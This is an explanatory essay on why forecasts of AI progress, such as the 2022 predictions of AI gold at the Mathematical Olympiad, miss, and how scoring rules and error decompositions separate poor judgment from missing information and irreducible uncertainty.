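# Forecasts of AI capabilities: how much of the error is bad judgment and how much is unavoidable

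## Three reasons a forecast of AI progress can be wrong

Forecasts of AI progress are predictions about what AI systems will be able to do by some date, usually with a probability. They come from surveys of researchers, forecasting tournaments, and statisticians' extrapolations from past test results. Governments and companies plan around them. For several years most of these forecasts have been too low, and it is not obvious whether the forecasters reasoned badly or nobody could have done much better.

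The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students work on six very hard problems, and about 8% of them win gold. In 2022 a group of "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments, put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal level by 2025 at 2.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Experts put it at 8.6%. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system reached that level, solving five of the six problems and earning 35 of 42 points, as Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. The Olympiad's coordinators graded its solutions.

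An event with a 2.3% chance happens about one time in 43, so the miss alone does not show that the forecast was bad. If someone correctly assigns 2.3% to each of 43 unrelated events, there is a 63% chance that at least one will happen, and the 2022 tournament had 172 questions. There is also a selection problem, because people talk about the Olympiad forecast because it missed. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) note in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* that isolated predictions are not a reliable guide to accuracy, especially when someone picks them out after the event.

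The experts gave gold in 2025 a probability 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did, so the result should shift the odds between the two forecasts toward the experts' by that factor. But we can't tell from a single outcome what the right probability was in 2022, and it might have been 40% or 2.3%.

### Bad reasoning, missing information and chance

One possibility is *forecaster error*, which a better reasoner could have avoided with the same information. The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* describes two doctors who receive identical information about a patient and reach very different diagnoses, perhaps only because one decided in the morning and the other in the afternoon. At least one of them has misread the evidence. Kahneman, a psychologist, calls this kind of variation noise. Averaging the opinions of many doctors would cancel much of it, but wouldn't correct a mistake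 that the whole profession shares. The Olympiad forecast was a forecaster error if the research already public in 2022 justified a much higher number.

A forecast can also be wrong because of an *information gap*, which means the forecaster would have avoided the error by knowing something that others know or could find out. For example, researchers had followed thousands of American families since around 2000, and hundreds of other researchers tried to predict the children's school grades at 15 from survey answers collected up to age nine. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, later interviewed 40 of the families to learn why even the best algorithm did poorly. It predicted that one girl, Lola, would average 3.04 on a scale from 1 to 4, but she averaged 3.75. During a difficult stretch at home, an elderly neighbor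 had got her ready for school every morning, a fact the neighbor knew but the survey data did not include.

Forecasters who rely on public sources lack some of the existing evidence about AI progress, because companies test their models before releasing them. By September 23, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier model on tasks with checkable results, relying partly on information from Anthropic (METR, 2026). The summary came out on November 9, the day the model was released, so even a careful forecaster working from public sources in October could not have used it.

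The remaining reason is *irreducible uncertainty*, the error that even a perfect reasoner makes with a given body of information. In weather, for example, tiny differences in the state of the atmosphere grow until forecasting more than two weeks ahead is virtually impossible, according to the survey of predictability in *As good as it gets?*. Lundberg and colleagues describe Bella, a cheerful child with two employed parents, whose grades at 15 were far worse than anyone would have guessed. Her father had died unexpectedly after the researchers collected the data for the prediction, and her mother had become depressed.

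Lundberg and colleagues count both Lola's neighbor and the death of Bella's father as "irreducible error", because they hold the survey answers fixed and ask how well anyone could predict from those alone. That convention is sensible for their purpose, but "irreducible" has no meaning until one specifies the *information set*, everything the forecaster is assumed to know. If a forecaster could have telephoned the neighbor, the error in predicting Lola's grades came from an information gap, whereas no call made when Bella was nine would have helped predict her grades.

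The date of the forecast matters for the same reason. Martin and colleagues point out that predicting a film's total takings is much easier after its opening weekend than before its release. By August 2024, an earlier Google DeepMind system had reached silver-medal level at the Olympiad, with 28 points. A forecaster who gave gold a good chance at that point had more information than everyone who answered in 2022, but did not necessarily have better judgment.

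The error in forecasts of the Olympiad result may have been avoidable, even though the methods changed so much. The 2024 system needed experts to translate the problems into a formal language and then two to three days of computing. The 2025 system worked in ordinary language within the contest's 4.5 hours. Nobody in 2022 could have described that route in detail, but a forecaster didn't need to. If there were several plausible routes to gold, the chance that at least one would work may have been high even though each was unlikely to work on its own.

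### How to score a probability

A probability forecast assigns a probability to each possible outcome, such as 70% for snow tomorrow and 30% for no snow. If it doesn't snow, the forecast was not exactly wrong, because it gave that outcome a 30% chance. We can still measure the distance between the probability and the outcome, and average it over many forecasts.

The *Brier score* is the most common measure. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The snow forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it snows and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, which is a useful baseline. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* notes that some researchers still use the formula Glenn Brier published in 1950,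 which gives exactly double these values for yes-or-no questions, so scores from different studies may not be directly comparable.

The *logarithmic score* is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. For the same forecast, the score is −ln 0.7 = 0.357 if it snows and −ln 0.3 = 1.204 if it doesn't. Lower is better here too, although some forecasting sites leave off the minus sign, which makes higher scores better.

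The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on confident forecasts that turn out wrong. The superforecasters gave Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance, for a Brier score of 0.955. A forecast of 0.1% would have scored 0.998, which is barely worse. On the logarithmic score, the same two forecasts get 3.77 and 6.91, and a forecast of 0% would have received an infinite penalty. The ranking of forecasters on surprising events can therefore depend heavily on which score researchers use.

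With the Brier and logarithmic scores, forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they believe, whereas cruder scores can reward exaggeration. Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts, gives an example in its *Scores FAQ*. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred, so higher is better, and the question is whether a fair die will land on six. The honest forecast of about 17% scores 0.72 on average, but an exaggerated 5% scores 0.80.

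The different sources of error can also be measured with a die. Someone who says one in six before the throw can expect a Brier score of 0.139, and no skill will lower it. Someone who says 5% can expect 0.153, and the extra 0.014 is forecaster error. Suppose instead that the die has already landed under a cup. A person who has lifted the cup scores 0, so the 0.139 that looked like pure chance is now an information gap. The main difficulty in doing the same for the Olympiad is that nobody knows the right probability, as everyone does for a die.

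*Calibration* is a different test. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose a day for a picnic.

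Calibration on rare events also takes a very long time to check. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool*, imagines a world with a 2% chance of a great catastrophe each year. On average it takes fifty years for one to occur, and until then people who say roughly 0% have the better record. Even after the catastrophe, the Brier scores barely differ. If the only catastrophe in fifty years comes in the last year, the squared errors of a forecaster who always said 2% add up to 0.98, compared with 1.00 for one who always said 0%.

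### What the forecasts are about, and who makes them

Many AI forecasts concern a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems, such as a collection of competition mathematics problems. Benchmarks suit forecasters because they produce a definite number on a definite day. But the score may be a poor guide to anything else, so a forecast can get it right and still mislead people about what the system is good for. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's own benchmark index, met the group's standard for its employees.

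The *time horizon* is an attempt at a more meaningful unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in software and research. The researchers first estimate how long each task takes a skilled person. They then have an AI model attempt the tasks and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human working time. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. If that is two hours, the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours; the model itself may need a few minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks the measure for new systems, also uses an 80% version, which is shorter. (Forecasters sometimes use "time horizon" for how far ahead a prediction looks. That is a separate idea.)

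*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, so some of the gap between a forecast and the result will come from the measurement.

Judging a score requires a *baseline*, a simple rule such as "nothing will change" or "the trend will continue". On questions about whether a war will start this month, a person who always says no could beat a Brier score of 0.05, even though that score sounds excellent. A common way to compare the two is to divide the forecaster's Brier score by the baseline's and subtract the result from 1. A score of 0.15 against a baseline of 0.20 gives 0.25, and a negative value means the baseline did better.

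If a forecaster loses to a baseline by more than luck can explain, that is about the clearest sign of forecaster error, because the baseline uses only information the forecaster also had. This happens to good forecasters too. Across all the subjects of the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat either of those two baselines. Sempere cautions, though, that a "no change" forecast does well until the year it fails, and for AI that may be the year people care about.

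*Superforecasters* are people who had top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a recurring survey on AI, the criteria include ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of such a tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes their record as one over short time spans, and Sempere suspects that the habits behind it may not carry over. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for the next few months of world politics, but it could be a bad one for several years of AI research. If that rule produced the 2.3% forecast, the Olympiad miss was at least partly forecaster error, though one forecast is not enough to show that it was.

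### Why the source of the error matters

Martin and colleagues observe that poor methods and inherent unpredictability can produce the same failed prediction. More effort helps when the methods are poor, but only up to a point when the outcome is inherently unpredictable. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) similarly argues, in mathematical terms, that a better method can remove only the avoidable part of the error, and that reducing the rest takes more information.

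If a forecast is wrong because of forecaster error, one can look for better forecasters, train the existing ones or correct their answers. For instance, when experts' dates for AI milestones are consistently too late, a reader can move them earlier. But this is only safe if the pattern comes from the experts' reasoning. If the past misses were bad luck, the correction adds error to forecasts that were fine.

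When forecasters lack information that an AI company has, the remedy is disclosure. METR could assess Claude Mythos 5.2 early because it had access to the model, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher at Anthropic. Recruiting more skilled outside forecasters would have been a poor substitute for any of these.

When uncertainty can't be reduced, it is better to make plans that don't depend on dates. Lundberg and colleagues advise decision makers to expect inaccurate predictions and to care less about accuracy than about whether their decisions lead to better outcomes. An examination board worried about AI can test the newest models on its take-home mathematics paper every summer and have a replacement ready, instead of guessing the year in which models will pass.

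Sometimes the exact probability makes no difference to a decision. If a precaution costs $1 and prevents a loss of $100, it is worth taking whenever the probability of that loss is above 1%, so the superforecasters' 2.3% and the experts' 8.6% both justify it. If it costs $5, only the experts' forecast justifies it, so it matters which group had the better reasons.

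## What a limit on predictability is and whether it can be measured

It would be easier to judge whether the superforecasters or the experts had better reasons about the Olympiad if we knew how well anyone could have done. The *predictability ceiling* is the best expected score that any forecaster could reach on a set of questions, given a stated body of information. (Because lower scores are better, the ceiling is a minimum for the score.)

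Nobody can calculate the ceiling for AI progress as one can for a die, but there are ways to get partial evidence.

### Two parts of an expected Brier score

Suppose an event has a true chance p of happening, and a forecaster gives it the probability f. With probability p the event happens and the Brier score is (1 − f)². Otherwise the score is f². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²

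Multiplying out gives p − 2pf + f², and adding and subtracting p² turns this into

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is the irreducible uncertainty. It does not contain f, so no forecast can change it. The second term is the forecaster error, which is zero only when f equals p. *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (Nakatani and Hashimoto, 2026) derives the same split for medical predictions, where every patient has a different risk, by averaging each term over the patients.

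If the true chance is 0.3 and the forecaster says 0.1, the irreducible part is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and the forecaster error is 0.2² = 0.04, for an expected total of 0.25. Someone who says 0.5 is also off by 0.2, so their expected total is the same. A forecaster with a definite opinion and some knowledge of the subject may therefore do no better than someone who says 0.5 because they have no idea.

The second term is a square, so small errors add very little to the score. Saying 25% when the true probability is 30% adds only 0.0025. Most of a typical Brier score therefore comes from how uncertain the questions are, so a mediocre score is weak evidence of mediocre judgment.

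### How information changes the irreducible part

The "true chance" in this formula depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose an AI system will take a public test, and the company that built it runs private trials first. The trials go well a quarter of the time, and the chance of a pass then rises to 0.9. Otherwise it falls to 0.1. The overall chance is 0.3, so an outsider who says 30% is making no mistake and can expect a score of 0.21. An insider who has seen the trials says 90% or 10%, depending on the results, and can expect a score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 either way.

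We can now divide up the score of the outsider who said 10%:

| Part of the expected Brier score | Size |
| --- | --- |
| Forecaster error, from saying 10% when public information supports 30% | 0.04 |
| Information gap, from not having seen the private trials | 0.12 |
| Irreducible uncertainty, which remains even for the insider | 0.09 |
| Total | 0.25 |

The insider also says 10% three times out of four, so this outsider will often look shrewd afterwards. The outsider's forecast was still an error, because the outsider could not tell those cases from the others.

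The information gap of 0.12 is also the variance of the insider's forecasts, 0.25 × 0.6² + 0.75 × 0.2². Nakatani and Hashimoto prove that the two are equal whenever both forecasters are ideal and one knows everything the other knows and more. Information is therefore valuable to the extent that it justifies moving forecasts away from the average, and moving them without justification makes the score worse.

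Holzmann and Eulert (2014) prove in *The role of the information set for forecasting* that more information improves an ideal forecaster's expected score unless it leaves the forecast unchanged. Real forecasters can do worse with more information. For example, an insider who saw the trials but found them confusing, and so answered 50% every time, would have an expected score of 0.25, worse than that of an outsider who said 30%.

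### The same split with the logarithmic score

With the logarithmic score, the irreducible part is the *entropy* of the event, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The avoidable part is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far the forecast probabilities are from the true ones. For a yes-or-no event it is

p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

When p is 0.3 and f is 0.1, the entropy is 0.611 and the divergence is 0.154, so the expected score is 0.765. If f is 0.5 instead, the divergence is 0.082. The two forecasts have the same expected Brier score, but the 10% forecast has a worse expected logarithmic score because it is closer to ruling out something that happens 30% of the time.

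The insider's expected logarithmic score is 0.325, which is 0.286 better than the 0.611 of an outsider who says 30%. This difference is the *mutual information* between the trials and the event. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* starts from the known result that mutual information equals the largest improvement anyone can get from using a body of information rather than ignoring it.

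The paper then grades a forecaster by the ratio of the improvement achieved to the improvement available. Suppose a timid insider says 70% after good trials and 20% after bad ones. The insider's expected score is 0.382, an improvement of 0.229 over ignoring the trials. That is 80% of the improvement the information allows. For real events, the ratio is only as accurate as the estimate of the limit.

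### How the limit changes with distance, and when history can reveal it

The further ahead the forecast looks, the less current information usually helps. A simple example is a series in which each value is a fixed fraction φ of the previous one plus random noise. For a forecast h steps ahead, *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* gives the largest possible improvement as

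−½ ln(1 − φ^(2h))

For a series in which each value depends strongly on the last (φ = 0.95), the formula gives a limit of 1.16 at one step, 0.22 at ten and 0.02 at thirty. (The paper's text gives higher values for ten and thirty steps, which don't agree with the formula.) Today's value accounts for 90% of the variance of the next value, 36% of the variance ten steps ahead and about 5% thirty steps ahead. With φ = 0.3, the limit is only 0.047 at one step and 0.004 at two, so even a perfect method would barely beat forecasting the long-run average.

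Predictability doesn't always decline steadily as forecasts reach further ahead. In the paper's example of a monthly series with a strong yearly pattern, the current value is nearly useless for predicting six months ahead but very useful for predicting twelve. Someone who only tested forecasts up to six months ahead would wrongly conclude that the series was unpredictable beyond that point.

Estimating these limits from past data requires the series to be *stationary*, meaning that its statistical behavior stays the same over time. The method also needs a lot of data, and works best with at least 200 observations and forecasts based on no more than the last three values. It seems to work well under suitable conditions. In a companion study of more than 42,000 series, the estimated limits predicted which series forecasters' methods would later do badly on, with correlations between −0.41 and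 −0.72 for five of the six sampling frequencies.

AI progress meets neither condition. The Olympiad takes place once a year, so 200 results would take two centuries, and the winning approach changed from formal proofs to ordinary language between 2024 and 2025. A forecaster could study growth rates instead of levels, since growth may be steadier, but would have to assume that growth keeps behaving as it did. A new training method or a sudden rise in spending can break that assumption. The old estimates may then no longer apply, and collecting enough data for new ones may take a long time.

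A limit on predictability still exists at every date, because its definition does not require stationarity. Without stationarity, however, the limit cannot be estimated from past data.

### Estimating a ceiling from many similar cases

When the same situation occurs many times, researchers can estimate the limit on predictability without a theory of what causes the outcomes. If a thousand people say what a particular lottery ticket is worth to them, their answers will differ. A forecaster who knows only the details of the lottery must make the same prediction for everyone, and predicting the average answer minimizes squared error. Without more information, the forecaster cannot reduce the error that remains, which comes from the spread of answers around that average.

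Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, turn this idea into a score for economic theories. Their algorithm, Table Lookup, finds the best prediction separately for every distinct case, and they test it on data it has not seen. Its error serves as an estimate of the best achievable error. A theory's *completeness* is then

(baseline error − theory's error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

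For example, suppose always saying 50% has an error of 0.25, a theory has an error of 0.22, and the lowest achievable error is 0.21. The theory is then 75% complete, because its improvement of 0.03, though small, is three quarters of the 0.04 that was possible.

Completeness varies a lot between real theories. Cumulative Prospect Theory, Tversky and Kahneman's account of how people weigh risks, was 95% complete at predicting how people value lotteries, despite a mean squared error of 67.38. The best model of how people go wrong when they try to imitate a random process was only 24% complete. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that 55% accuracy would be a striking success in predicting the direction of stock prices but very weak in predicting the motion of the Earth, so we can't judge from raw accuracy how much a model could still improve.

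The random-process data suit a lookup table because each case is a string of seven zeros and ones, so there are only 128 distinct cases. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) likewise finds the estimate reliable in experiments with many observations of each distinct case. Because such data are rare outside the laboratory, *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes a substitute, which is to train a flexible machine-learning program and treat its error as the lowest achievable. But the program may miss something, which would make the theory under test look more complete than it is.

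Lundberg and colleagues divide the squared error in predicting children's school grades, the task from the previous section, into *irreducible error*, the spread among children with identical survey answers, and *learning error*, the distance between the prediction and the average for such children. The data had 12,942 items per child. Even if every item were a yes-or-no question, there would be more possible combinations of answers than atoms in the universe, and researchers had only 2,121 children to learn from, so a lookup table cannot work.

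The best algorithm removed 19% of the squared error that comes from predicting the average grade for everyone. We don't know how the remaining 81% divides between irreducible error and learning error. The interviews revealed plausible sources of the irreducible part, including questions that were too coarse. For example, a girl called Hennessey had described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest of four answers, which didn't show that her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. The algorithm predicted a grade average of 2.71 for her, and she got 1.25. But we can't tell from 40 families how much of the total error such things explain.

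More data doesn't always help, either. Data on more children reduces learning error but leaves irreducible error the same. Asking more questions about each child reduces irreducible error, but may increase learning error because there are more combinations to learn about.

Learning error is also not quite the same as forecaster error, because even the best possible statistician would get some of the averages wrong with only 2,121 children. If the information set includes the limited number of past cases, some learning error is unavoidable too. This matters for AI because a forecaster in 2022 had only a few comparable milestones to learn from.

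It also wasn't clear which milestones were comparable. Forecasters could group Olympiad gold with other contests between people and machines, with mathematics benchmarks, or with hard research goals that experts expected within a few years, and each group might give a different probability. This is the *reference class problem*. According to *On Individual Risk* (2014), it has no unambiguous solution, although people can often defend a reasonable choice.

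### Can anyone know that a ceiling has been reached?

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that nobody can measure the limit on predictability. They accept that some error may be truly random, but the error we observe also comes from imperfect models and badly measured inputs and outcomes. We don't know what data people will be able to collect or how powerful algorithms will become, so we can't say how much of today's error will eventually disappear. They make the same argument about the school grades, which were hard to predict from the measurements available but may be easy to predict one day.

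Yan and Rahal make this argument in a short correspondence in *Nature Computational Science*. It is conceptual, and they report no new experiment. I think it is strongest against people who call an outcome "unpredictable" without saying what information it can't be predicted from.

However, it combines two possibilities that have different consequences. New data changes the information set, which creates a new ceiling. The insider's trials cut the error from 0.21 to 0.09, but an error of 0.21 was still unavoidable for an outsider without access to them. Likewise, data collected after 2022 doesn't change the ceiling for a forecast made that year.

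New methods are a more serious problem. Someone may find a better way to use the same information, and repeated failures to find one don't prove that nobody will. So even with the information fixed, we may only be able to estimate a range for the ceiling on predictability.

An upper limit on irreducible uncertainty is easy to estimate, even when the exact amount is unknown. If a forecaster who uses public information averages a score of 0.12 over many questions, the irreducible uncertainty on those questions can't be much above 0.12, allowing for luck. Anyone else who had the same information and scored 0.18 on the same questions made avoidable errors of about 0.06 or more.

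The other end is a minimum for the irreducible part of the error, and finding it generally takes repeated cases with differing outcomes. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) studies programs that guess which emotion people will see in a text. People disagree about the same text, so no program can match every label, and this puts a ceiling on how well any program can do. The paper's estimates of how close a program had come to that ceiling ranged from 0.38 to 1.03, depending on the estimator, where 1 means reaching it. That range is too wide to be much use, but the paper could still conclude that at least about a third of the error was irreducible.

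AI milestones don't repeat, so the minimum possible forecast error mostly can't be measured. Evidence can show that forecasters made avoidable errors, but it can't prove that an error was unavoidable. If many capable people with different methods and good incentives all fail to do better, that is a reason to suspect that they are near the limit of predictability. It is weaker evidence than a single person's success would be that better forecasts were possible.

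### Why one outcome cannot reveal the true chance

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) compares two worlds. In the first, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the second, God chose half of all days at random before the start of time and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. The chance of rain tomorrow is 0.5 in the first world and either 0 or 1 in the second, but no amount of rainfall data could show which world we are in, because the same record fits both.

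The problem is even worse with a single event, because a forecaster who said 100% gets the best possible score if the event happens, even if the true chance was 30%. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes the same difficulty in training AI forecasters. Ideally they would learn from the correct probability, but developers can observe only one outcome for each event.

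In the rain example, if someone could reliably predict which days would be wet, we would have to give up the view that every day is a coin toss. Roth and colleagues conclude that the probability of a single event can't be known but can be contested. Several kinds of evidence can count against a forecaster without revealing the true chance.

### Indirect tests of forecaster error

The most direct evidence that some of a forecaster's error is avoidable is that another forecaster does better. Two people who answer the same questions with the same information face the same irreducible uncertainty, so it cancels out, and the difference between their expected scores is the difference between their forecaster errors. One can estimate this difference from the forecasts and outcomes alone. If the better forecaster had more information, part of the difference is due to that information.

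Disagreement between two forecasters can reveal correctable error even when neither has a better score. Suppose one gives an average probability of 40% and the other 20% on the same 200 unrelated questions. If about 40% of the events happen, the second forecaster was wrong on average, and if about 30% happen, both were. Roth and colleagues prove that when two models differ substantially on many cases, there is always a large group of cases on which data can show that at least one model is wrong on average. Correcting that model's average for the group then improves it.

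These comparisons need many questions. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) considers events with a true chance of 50% and a forecaster who is always off by 10 percentage points. That forecaster has a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true chances over 100 questions, and about a 2% chance over 400. Both figures assume that the outcomes are unrelated, which is doubtful for AI forecasts because many of the questions depend on the same advances. MacKay won his department's 2010 World Cup forecasting contest by a margin of 0.002 over 64 matches, and concludes that he was probably lucky.

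A baseline can serve as the rival forecaster, and a good one also gives a rough idea of how hard the questions were. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) uses market prices as a baseline for AI forecasters, because an event can be very uncertain a week ahead and almost settled a few hours before the deadline. But market prices can reflect the same mistakes as the forecasts being compared with them, so matching their accuracy does not show that a forecaster has reached the limit on predictability.

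Averaging forecasts reveals another kind of avoidable error. If the true chance of an event is 30% and two forecasters say 10% and 50%, each has an expected squared error of 0.25, while their average forecast of 30% has an expected squared error of 0.21. The gain of 0.04 equals the variance of the two forecasts and is the same whether or not the event happens. So if forecasters have the same information, their average avoidable error is at least the variance of their forecasts, which we can calculate before knowing the outcome. Their avoidable error may be far larger if they share a mistake, which is why studies of tournaments on world events separate bias from noise and from lack of information.

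Asking a person the same question twice isolates the noise in their judgment, provided they have neither learned anything in between nor remembered their first answer. This is easier with AI systems. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) ran a forecaster built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 ten times on each question and averaged the answers. Averaging lowered the Brier score by 6.6%, from about 0.152 to 0.142. The forecaster also searched for news, so some of the gain may have come from finding different articles, but much of it probably came from averaging out noise.

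Contradictions are the last kind of evidence, and in one respect the strongest, because they reveal avoidable error before the outcome is known. Suppose someone gives 60% to an event and also 60% to its not happening. The squared errors of the two answers add up to 0.52 whether or not the event happens, while answering 50% to each would have given 0.50. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves that for any contradictory set of forecasts, there is a consistent set that scores better in every possible outcome. A forecaster who thinks Olympiad gold is more likely by 2025 than by 2030 has therefore made an avoidable error.

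The theorem does not determine how much of the error comes from contradictions or which forecasts to change. Yuan and colleagues generated related questions for each original one, such as its opposite, and tested several ways to remove the contradictions. Moving the probabilities to a nearby consistent set improved the Brier score on the original questions by only 2.8%. They also trained a model on past outcomes and gave it the forecaster's reasoning. This improved the score by 9.3%, though some of the gain may come from correcting errors unrelated to the contradictions. When they had a language model reconcile the forecasts without special training, all the contradictions disappeared, but the score got 4.0% worse.

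## What tournaments on world events show about the ceiling

AI milestones are rare, but tournaments on world events have put the same hundreds of questions to thousands of people. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored the best-known one from 2011 to 2015. One question was whether Serbia would become a candidate for the European Union by the end of 2011. The researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to training in probability and some to teams. Each year they also put the most accurate 2%, the original superforecasters, in elite teams.

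All three measures improved accuracy, which means much of the original error was avoidable. Researchers can also use the tournament data to estimate what kind of error it was.

### Bias, information and noise

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, start from an imaginary collection of signals. It contains every past and future fact that makes an event more or less likely. The event happens if the signals add up to more than zero. A forecaster sees some of them, misses others, mistakes some irrelevant facts for signals, and so forms an impression Z of the true total Z*. The model then defines three quantities:

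- Bias is the average of Z minus the average of Z*.
- Information is the covariance of Z and Z*, which measures how far the impression moves with the truth.
- Noise is whatever variance in Z is left after subtracting that covariance.

Suppose someone has to forecast whether two coin tosses will both come up heads. If they see the first toss, they will say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. This variation counts as information because it follows the outcome. If they mistake a toss from another game for the first one, their forecasts vary just as much, but all of the variation is noise. Someone who has seen neither toss and wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36% instead of 25%, an error due to bias.

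The model sets the variance of Z* to 1, so information runs from 0 to 1. If a forecaster has information γ, the unseen signals have variance 1 − γ, and the forecast is

Φ(Z / √(1 − γ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the impression into a probability. This is the right formula for someone with no bias or noise. The model assumes that everyone uses it, because people don't know about their own bias and noise. If they did know, they would correct for them, and the forecasts would no longer reveal how much there had been.

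To fit the model, Satopää and colleagues took yes-or-no questions that had been open for at most 180 days and worded each so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. They mostly used the forecasts that stood 30 days before the answer. For each pair of groups, they estimated bias, noise and information jointly from 87 to 191 questions. The benefit of reducing noise depends on how much bias and information a group has, so they changed the three quantities in all six possible orders and averaged the results.

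The table gives the fall in the expected Brier score for each comparison and the share of that fall due to each part. The shares are calculated from the paper's percentages and may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Comparison | Fall in Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training, for individuals | 7% | 11% | 0% | 89% |
| Training, for teams | 12% | 7% | 11% | 82% |
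| Teamwork, for untrained people | 14% | 26% | 14% | 59% |
| Teamwork, for trained people | 18% | 34% | 21% | 45% |
| Superforecasters against trained teams | 33% | 30% | 19% | 51% |
| Superforecasters against untrained individuals | 47% | 32% | 17% | 50% |

Noise reduction is the largest part in every row, even though the designers of the training meant it to correct biases. The result for noise is also the most certain. The estimated probability that superforecasters were less noisy than trained teams was close to 100%, compared with 73% for being less biased. Superforecasters also had more information (0.60, compared with 0.32 for untrained individuals), but Satopää and colleagues attribute their success more to discipline than to unusually sharp readings of the news.

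Even the superforecasters made avoidable errors. About ten days before questions closed, they became more biased than ordinary teams because they gave too little probability to late surprises. Satopää and colleagues suspect the superforecasters were trying too hard to win. Cutting a forecast from 5% to 0.5% slightly improves the score whenever the event doesn't happen, which is nearly always the case.

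The model also assumes that the signals follow a normal distribution, that everyone in a group has the same expected bias, information and noise, and that the questions are independent with the same base rate of change, about 19%. Simulations suggest that mild violations do little harm, and forecasts on different questions in the tournament had an average correlation of only 0.12. Questions about AI are less independent. If forecasters missed twenty benchmark results because of one new training method, the model would count those misses as twenty independent pieces of evidence of bias. The noise category is also broad enough to include overconfidence, and it could absorb systematic effects that the model leaves out.

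The model also can't locate the predictability ceiling. Information of 1 means knowing the future, and the model doesn't distinguish signals that don't exist yet from signals the forecaster failed to look up. Its information part therefore combines the information gap with irreducible uncertainty. Setting the superforecasters' bias and noise to zero while keeping their estimated information doesn't give a ceiling either. The resulting expected Brier score is about 0.10, but they actually scored 0.08, which is better.

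### Sports, films and a dispute about the limit

If noise is the main problem, averaging many forecasts should help a lot. In a follow-up paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also reduce bias and extract more information. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. A trader who knows something the others don't can profit by trading on it, which moves the price, so many economists expected markets to come close to the best possible forecast.

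*Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) measures how much better markets are than very simple methods, using more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films. Its simple rule for football starts from 58%, the share of games that home teams win, and adds half the difference between the two teams' recent winning rates. If the home team has won 12 of its last 16 games and the visitors have won 4, the rule gives the home team a 58% + 25% = 83% chance of winning.

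Accuracy here is measured by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error. In forecasting the final points difference, the Las Vegas betting market had an error of 13.3 points. The simple rule's error was about 3% larger, and that of a poll of football enthusiasts was 1% larger. For films, a model that used the number of screens and web searches did 6% worse than the market at predicting the opening weekend's takings, with errors measured on a logarithmic scale. In dollars, the market was typically off by a factor of 1.9 and the model by a factor of 2.0.

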